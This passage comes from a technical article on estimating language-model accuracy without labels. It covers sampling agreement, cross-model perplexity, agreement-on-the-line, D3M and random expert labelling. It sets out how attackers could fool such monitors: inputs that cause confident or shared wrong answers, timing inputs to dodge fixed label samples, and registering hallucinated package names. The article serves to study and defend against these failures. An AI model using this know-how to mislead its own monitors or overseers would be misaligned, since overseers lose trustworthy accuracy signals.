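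Part of this agreement comes from the order of the options. Ding shuffled the options on 48 questions and found that GPT-4.1 chose the same content in every order on only 56% of them, and GPT-4.1 mini on 35%. An operator could expose some of these errors by shuffling the options between samples, but this works only for multiple-choice questions. A few answer keys also appear to be wrong, which makes the models look more overconfident than they are.

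The students didn't record which model versions they used, so Ding repeated the comparison with known versions and 20 samples per question. GPT-4.1 again had 89% agreement and 48% accuracy, so an unrecorded change of model is unlikely to explain the gap.

### Larger models and models that reason

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, compared language models of nine sizes. Errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew, but errors that a model repeated in all 15 samples stayed about as common or increased slightly. If this holds for newer models, repeated sampling will fail to detect a growing proportion of the remaining errors.

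Semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning, separated right answers from inconsistent errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but from repeated errors with an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54. Much of this drop is expected, because the researchers defined repeated errors as those where the samples agreed. More surprisingly, methods that don't use sampling also did worse on repeated errors. Average token probability, for example, had an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.63. Adding signals from a second model helped.

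Reasoning has mixed effects, and it can make a model's wrong answers more likely to match. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested two Qwen3 models whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the weights. He drew eight samples for each problem and calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem would match. This chance was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons, typically by 13 percentage points. For the smaller model on GPQA, it rose from 65% to 77%. The pattern held when he compared only problems on which the model had made at least two errors in each mode.

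But the models also made far fewer errors when they reasoned. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right fell from 37% to 14% on average. Reasoning could therefore make the remaining errors harder to detect while reducing AC's total error. AC's error did fall in Ding's paired comparison for GPT-4.1 mini, from 28 points to 21, because reasoning before answering raised accuracy by 6 points and barely changed agreement.

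Reasoning can also reverse what a confidence score indicates. In Althoubi's smaller model, a higher probability for the final answer went with correct answers when reasoning was off and with errors when it was on. An operator who switches on reasoning without recalibrating the estimator could therefore treat wrong answers as more likely to be correct.

### Confident errors on questions the model can answer

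Some confident errors occur on questions that the model can otherwise answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) selected trivia questions that a model repeatedly answered correctly, then put each one into a different setting. In one setting, a child asks for help with a school project. In another, two students are preparing for a test, and the text contains a few spelling mistakes. The model answered some of the questions incorrectly in these new settings.

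The researchers measured certainty from token probabilities and semantic entropy, and chose the threshold that best separated right answers from these errors. Between 10 and 40% of the errors still had certainty above the threshold. A follow-up, *HACK* (2025), found a range of 9 to 43% across several models, prompts and measures of certainty. Both ranges are percentages of the errors on questions the model can answer, not of all its answers, so they don't give AC's error on a dataset.

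Tuning a model to follow instructions seemed to make the problem worse. About a fifth of these errors had a probability of at least 0.5 in the original Mistral model, and about a fifth had a probability of at least 0.9 in the tuned version. The same questions also tended to produce confident errors in both settings, far more often than by chance. An attacker could therefore search for harmless-sounding introductions that turn right answers into confident errors and then reuse them, though Simhi and colleagues didn't test such a search.

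### Telling an attack from ordinary errors

Checking a model's answers against the correct ones can reveal confident errors, but it usually can't show whether someone caused them. Suppose 80% of a model's answers are unanimous and 15% of those are wrong. If an attacker replaces a random 5% of the inputs with questions the model unanimously gets wrong, the share of unanimous answers that are wrong rises to about 20%. An operator who checked enough unanimous answers would notice the increase, but a switch to slightly harder medical questions could have the same effect. In *Unanimously Wrong*, the share was 13% on one standard set and 22% on another, with no attacker involved.

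In an experiment, researchers can isolate an attack's effect by comparing the model's answers to the original and altered inputs. But an operator normally has only the input that arrived. Other records could help reveal an attack, for example if most of the new errors came from a few recently created accounts, or if many inputs contained the same unusual sentence. If someone picks natural questions that the model gets wrong, as with SimpleQA, the text may contain no sign that the questions were chosen this way.

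Attackers can also exploit confident errors they didn't cause. Language models sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five models and found 104 invented package names that all five produced. An attacker can register a malicious package under such a name and wait for developers to install it. This targets developers rather than accuracy estimates. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) cites real incidents in which attackers registered invented names, though the models it tested almost never invented packages on realistic tasks.

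None of these studies documents an attacker misleading an accuracy monitor in use. This is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because the studies mostly tested models on fixed sets of questions and didn't examine the traffic of services that rely on such monitors. A successful attack would also be easy to miss, since the estimate would stay high and the operator would have no labels to check it against.

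## Checking with a second model or a few labels

Asking a model the same question repeatedly can't reveal an error that it makes every time. A second model can reveal the error if it gives a different answer, but if both models make the same mistake, their agreement makes the wrong answer look more likely to be correct. Having experts label a small random sample of the answers can reveal errors even when the models agree, but it costs more.

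### Scoring one model's answer with another

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, give a second language model, the verifier, a question together with the first model's answer. The verifier writes nothing. The operator only reads off the probability that it gives to each token of the answer. If the question is $x$, the answer has tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$, and $p_v$ stands for the verifier's probabilities, the cross-model perplexity is

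$$\mathrm{CMP}=\exp\!\left(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_v(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\right).$$

This is one divided by the geometric mean of the token probabilities. A value of 1 means that the verifier was certain of every token, and a large value means that it found the answer improbable. Cross-model entropy instead averages the entropy of the verifier's whole distribution over possible tokens $w$ at the same positions:

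$$\mathrm{CME}=-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{w}p_v(w\mid x,y_{<t})\log p_v(w\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

Suppose a model answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. The verifier assigns a probability of 98% to 1941 and 2% to 1942, and each year is a single token. CMP is 50 for the wrong answer and 1.02 for the right one. CME is about 0.1 nats for both, because the entropy at the first token depends only on the question. For one-token answers, CME therefore measures how unsure the verifier is about the question, but not whether it disagrees with the answer.

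Gorbett and Jana tested seven models with 270 million to 8 billion parameters, in 14 or 15 pairs per question set. The table gives the mean AUROC, with high perplexity or entropy treated as low confidence.

| Question set | CMP | CME | First model's own entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| TriviaQA with a supporting text | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| TriviaQA without a text | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
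| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

CMP was clearly better than the model's own entropy on MMLU, beating it in 12 of 15 pairs. On TriviaQA, the model's own entropy, which needs no second model, roughly matched or slightly beat the better cross-model score.

CMP did worst when Qwen-7B checked Mistral-7B's answers on TriviaQA with a supporting text. Its AUROC was 0.42, which is worse than chance, while Mistral's own entropy had an AUROC of 0.85. Gorbett and Jana attribute this to the two models having similar gaps in their knowledge. That can't be the whole explanation, because Mistral's perplexity on its own answers did even worse (0.30), and that score doesn't involve a verifier. Perplexity itself may be a poor signal for these answers, for example because it penalises unusual wording.

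A simpler check did better, though it takes more computing time. The verifier answered the question itself, and the researchers compared the two answers. This gave an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.79 on the first three question sets and 0.90 on GSM8K, for pairs in which the verifier was more than five points more accurate than the first model. An operator with a better model would often just use it, and one already running the best available model has no stronger verifier. Gorbett and Jana did not test verifiers weaker than the model they check.

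They also did not test adversarial inputs or accuracy estimates for whole datasets. An operator could estimate accuracy by using CMP as the score in ATC and counting the answers with CMP below a threshold. To mislead this estimate, an attacker would need inputs for which both models assign high probability to the same wrong answer. Someone with the weights of both models could search for such inputs directly, but it is unknown how hard this would be.

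### Agreement as an accuracy estimate

The share of inputs on which two models give the same answer can also serve as an accuracy estimate. Two models agree when both are right or when both give the same wrong answer. The first model is right when both are right or when it alone is. Subtracting one from the other gives the error of the estimate:

$$\text{agreement}-\text{accuracy}=P(\text{same wrong answer})-P(\text{only the first model is right}).$$

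If two models give the same wrong answer on 10% of questions and only the first is right on another 10%, their agreement rate equals the first model's accuracy. Shared mistakes therefore don't distort the accuracy estimate when these two rates match, but the operator usually can't tell whether they match on new data.

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a way around this for many ordinary shifts. Earlier researchers had noticed that if they plotted many models' accuracy on target data against their accuracy on source data, the points often fell on a straight line, after a transformation that stretches the scale near 0 and 100%. Baek and colleagues found that agreement between pairs of neural networks then falls on nearly the same line:

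$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{target accuracy})=a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{source accuracy})+b,$$
$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{target agreement})=a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{source agreement})+b.$$

Here $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. The operator can fit $a$ and $b$ to the agreements, which need no labels, and put the known source accuracy into the first equation. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer collection of images like those in CIFAR-10, the agreement line had $a=0.857$ and $b=-0.205$. For a model with 95% source accuracy, this line gives an estimated accuracy of 88.6%, while the line through the actual accuracies gives 87.9%.

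An operator can also tell that the estimate is unreliable if the agreements are scattered. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from different hospitals, neither accuracies nor agreements fell on a line. Where the linear pattern held, the mean error was at most 2 points. However, Baek and colleagues had at least 150 models for most shifts, and the matching lines appeared only with neural networks. They have no proof that the lines must match.

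### Agreement-on-the-line for language models

Companies usually adapt large pretrained models instead of training many networks from scratch, and copies of one model may make nearly the same mistakes. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tests whether the method still works in this case. The main question-answering experiment used models from the GPT-2, OPT and Llama families, trained further on SQuAD and tested on similar questions about other texts. The errors in the table are percentages of the true score, so a 5% error on a score of 80 is 4 points.

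| Source of the texts | Agreement-on-the-line | ATC | AC | DoC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 3.6% | 19.1% | 30.9% | 9.2% |
| Amazon reviews | 3.6% | 24.4% | 34.9% | 7.3% |
| *New York Times* | 1.6% | 4.0% | 26.0% | 2.8% |
| New Wikipedia articles | 6.3% | 5.2% | 26.0% | 7.5% |

The method was much better than ATC on Reddit and Amazon texts, where the language differs most from Wikipedia's, and slightly worse on new Wikipedia articles.

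The accuracy estimate depends heavily on how the operator produces the collection of models. On Reddit texts, the estimate's error was 9.6% when the researchers used copies of GPT-2 that differed only in the order of the training data, 13.9% when the copies were trained on different subsets of the data, and 3.5% when each copy started with a different random output layer. Copies that are too similar agree almost as often on target data as on source data, so the method estimates almost no drop in accuracy.

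On 12 image shifts, the agreements did not fall closely enough on a line, and the researchers reported these results separately. ATC beat both versions of agreement-on-the-line on ten of the 12. On blurred ImageNet photographs, agreement-on-the-line had an error of over 70%, and ATC had an error of 16%. Agreement-on-the-line also failed on saved versions of the language model OLMo-7B that had not been trained further for the task. This is a serious limitation because many companies use language models with only a prompt.

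### D3M: an alarm instead of an estimate

An operator may only need to know whether a model has become worse. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, propose a monitor for this called D3M. It gives the classifier a last layer that outputs a probability distribution over the scores for each class. The monitor then works in four steps:

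1. For each input in a batch, draw a random set of scores, convert them into class probabilities, and draw a class from those.
2. Count how often the drawn class differs from the model's answer.
3. Repeat this many times and keep the largest share of disagreements.
4. Raise an alarm if this share is unusually high compared with batches of source data.

If "unusually high" means above 90% of the source values, about 10% of batches cause a false alarm when the inputs have not changed.

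The table shows how often D3M raised an alarm when accuracy really had fallen.

| Data | Batches of 10 | Batches of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Heart disease records from other hospitals | 38% | 69% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 40% | 74% |
| Camelyon17 | 89% | 99% |

On the heart disease records, the detection rate for batches of 50 had a standard deviation of 33 points across training runs. Detectron, the method from *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, detected 82 to 96% of the declines with batches of 50, but it needs the training data after deployment, and hospitals may not be allowed to keep that data.

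D3M also ignores many harmless changes. A model trained on records from before 2018 to predict deaths in hospital remained about as accurate in later years, and D3M rarely raised an alarm, although methods that only compare inputs often did. When Nguyen and colleagues trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and then mixed in patients over 85, accuracy fell and D3M detected the drop. They say disagreement is a suitable signal if the decline comes from covariate shift, and that D3M does not yet work for language models that classify from a prompt alone.

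D3M tends to miss wrong answers that are as confident as the answers they replace. At the standard softmax temperature, the probability that a drawn class differs from the model's answer is one minus the model's confidence in that answer. The average disagreement over a batch is therefore one minus AC, and keeping the largest of many draws mostly adds an allowance for chance. Nguyen and colleagues adjust the temperature, which changes the scale, but confident answers still produce little disagreement, so an overconfidence attack makes an alarm less likely.

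### How often models make the same mistakes

D3M compares variants of one model. Separate models could protect better if they failed on different inputs, but several measurements suggest they often fail on the same ones.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, whereas random choices would match 33% of the time. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable. Wrong answer keys may explain part of this pattern, since good models will agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong.

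Recent models still make similar errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two responses. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. At that correlation, two judges with 92% accuracy would both be wrong on about 4.8% of items, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent. Disagreement between them would therefore expose only about 40% of either judge's errors, instead of 92%.

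A weaker model may expose more errors because its mistakes are different. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open ones. At that correlation, a small judge with 66% accuracy would expose about 55% of a leading judge's errors. But it would wrongly disagree with the leading judge on 30% of all items, so the operator would have to investigate many false alarms.

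Adding more models gives little further protection. If $k$ judges have an average error correlation of $\rho$, their average error rate is about as informative as that of

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured $\rho=0.39$ for nine models from seven families, which gives 2.2 independent judges. Even an unlimited number of such models would be worth only 2.6. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. All nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and 29 of these unanimous answers were wrong. Kohli used the majority opinion of 100 people as the correct answer, and some items were ambiguous, so not every disagreement with the majority is a clear mistake.

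In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a vote can't show which one.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an even higher correlation, 0.77, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. This figure is harder to interpret because an unexpected event makes every reasonable forecaster wrong in the same direction.

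### What shared mistakes mean for an agreement monitor

A high correlation does not by itself make an accuracy estimate wrong. For the two leading judges above, agreement would be about 93.5% and accuracy 92%, an error of 1.5 points. If the judges were independent, agreement would be 85%, almost 7 points too low. An operator can also measure the usual amount of shared error on source data and correct for it. The correction fails when the new inputs cause more shared errors than the source data did, and an attacker could try to choose such inputs.

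Suppose an attacker replaces 20% of the target data with inputs to which all the operator's models give the same wrong answer, and the rest resembles the source data. Two models that agree on 85% of source inputs now agree on $0.8\times85\%+20\%=88\%$ of target inputs. For a model with 85% source accuracy, agreement-on-the-line estimates about 88% target accuracy, but the true figure is 68%. The operator can't detect the attack by looking for a poor linear fit, because model pairs with source agreement between 70% and 95% still fall almost exactly on a straight line.

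This attack works only if the crafted inputs transfer between models, and the evidence on that is mixed. Galil and El-Yaniv's image changes also worked on other classifiers, but those of Khanmohammadi and colleagues did not work well on other vision-language models. Difficult questions seem to transfer more easily. SimpleQA used GPT-4's mistakes to select its questions, and the reasoning models that Mei and colleagues tested also did badly on them. But none of these results shows how often different models give the same wrong answer to a crafted input. If they give different wrong answers, agreement falls and the attack can be detected.

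Keeping the second model secret makes a computed attack harder, since the attacker doesn't know which model to aim at. It helps less against questions that nearly every model gets wrong in the same way.

### Labelling a random sample

Checking a few answers against correct labels does not depend on how any model fails. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, ATC reported 84% when the true accuracy was 64%. If the operator draws 100 answers at random and experts find that 64 are right, the usual 95% interval for the accuracy is

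$$\hat p\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}=0.64\pm0.094,$$

or about 55 to 73%. The reported 84% is far outside it. A lucky sample could hide the problem, but at least 76 of the 100 answers would have to be right for the interval to reach 84%, and the chance of that is below 1%.

The interval's width depends on the number of labels and hardly at all on the size of the stream, so 100 labels are about as informative for a million answers as for 10,000. Smaller errors take more labels to detect. In the first section's example, AC was 4.75 points too high, and the operator would need about 630 labels for an 80% chance of detecting the error.

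The sample has to be random because the interval assumes that every answer had the same chance of selection. If the operator always checks the first 100 answers of the day, an attacker can send adversarial inputs after those. If the operator checks only answers with low confidence, the experts never see confident errors. The safest procedure is to draw the sample after the inputs have arrived, using random numbers that the attacker can't predict. If an attacker controls 20% of the stream, about 20 of the 100 checked answers will then be responses to the attacker's inputs, and the attacker can't prevent this.

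The operator can still check some kinds of answer more often than others. For example, experts might check 10% of the low-confidence answers and 1% of the high-confidence ones. Each checked answer then counts for 10 answers in the first group and for 100 in the second. This works as long as every answer has some chance of being checked and the operator knows that chance.

### Why the labels must be right

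A larger sample can't correct bad labels. If the true accuracy is 64% and experts accept a quarter of the wrong answers because they look plausible, the measured accuracy will be 73% on average, however many answers they check. Inputs that produce convincing wrong answers can therefore mislead human checkers too, so experts should ideally work out the answer before they see the model's.

Using another language model as the expert brings back the problem of shared mistakes. Kim and colleagues used leading models to grade others and found that each one overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company. Each one also underestimated the accuracy of better models, because it marked their right answers wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. The researchers recommend using correct labels to measure each judge's error on each model it grades.

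### Combining a few labels with many predictions

An operator with 100 expert labels and 100,000 confidence scores can use both. Let $s_i$ be the confidence in answer $i$, and let $c_i$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. With $N$ answers in total and a random sample of $n$ labelled ones, the combined estimate is

$$\hat a=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}s_i+\frac1n\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{sample}}(c_i-s_i).$$

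The first term is AC. The second measures how overconfident or underconfident the model was in the sample and corrects for it. Survey statisticians call this a difference estimator, and machine-learning researchers call the general approach prediction-powered inference. The estimate is correct on average whatever the scores are, because the expected mean of $c_i-s_i$ in a random sample equals its mean over all the answers.

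The quality of the scores affects only the interval's width. When $N$ is much larger than $n$, the 95% interval extends about $1.96\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(c-s)/n}$ on each side of the estimate. The table compares two models with 64% accuracy, each with 100 labels.

| Confidence scores | AC alone | Combined estimate | Sample alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated: half the answers at 0.95, half at 0.33 | 64% | 64% ± 7 points | 64% ± 9 points |
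| Misleading: right answers at 0.80, wrong ones at 0.95 | 85% | 64% ± 11 points | 64% ± 9 points |

With good scores, 100 labels give an estimate as precise as about 170 labels would alone. Misleading scores make the interval wider than it would be without them, but the estimate still centres on the true accuracy. The operator can prevent most of this widening by multiplying every $s_i$ by a weight estimated from the labels. If the scores are useless, the best weight is zero, and the estimate then uses only the labels.

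Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that if the judge model is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce the number of labels needed by more than half.

Other combinations are less safe, such as measuring how often a judge model accepts wrong answers on old data and using that rate to correct the judge's verdicts on new data. An attacker can make the correction too small by finding errors that the judge accepts more often. Measuring the rate on a random sample of the new data avoids this.

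Hossain and colleagues use labels to choose how to combine the votes of several judges. With 100 labelled examples from each of eight sets of factual claims, their method chose an ordinary majority vote every time. Choosing this way can prevent a bad choice of voting method, but it doesn't correct errors that most of the judges share.

They also show why operators should not treat every vote as a separate observation. Adding judges doesn't make up for having too few labelled items. When they compared two systems using ten judges on 100 items, counting all 1,000 votes separately gave a significant difference in 79% of samples, while counting each item once gave one in 52%.

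### Rare and targeted errors

A random sample measures overall accuracy well but can easily miss a small group of errors. If an attacker causes errors on 1% of inputs, a sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them. If the attacker causes errors on only 0.1% of inputs, that chance rises to 90%, and the operator would need about 3,000 labels for a 95% chance of seeing even one, which would probably look like an ordinary mistake.

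Concentrated attacks are easier to find if the operator checks each category separately. If crafted inputs are half of a category that makes up a tenth of the traffic, as in the first section, accuracy in that category drops from 80% to 40%. A sample of 100 answers from all traffic would include only about ten from that category, too few to estimate its accuracy to within less than roughly 30 points on each side. Drawing all 100 from that category narrows the interval to about 10 points on each side. This works only if the operator's categories match the attack. If the attacker targets a single customer or the name of one drug, the operator would have to check those answers directly.
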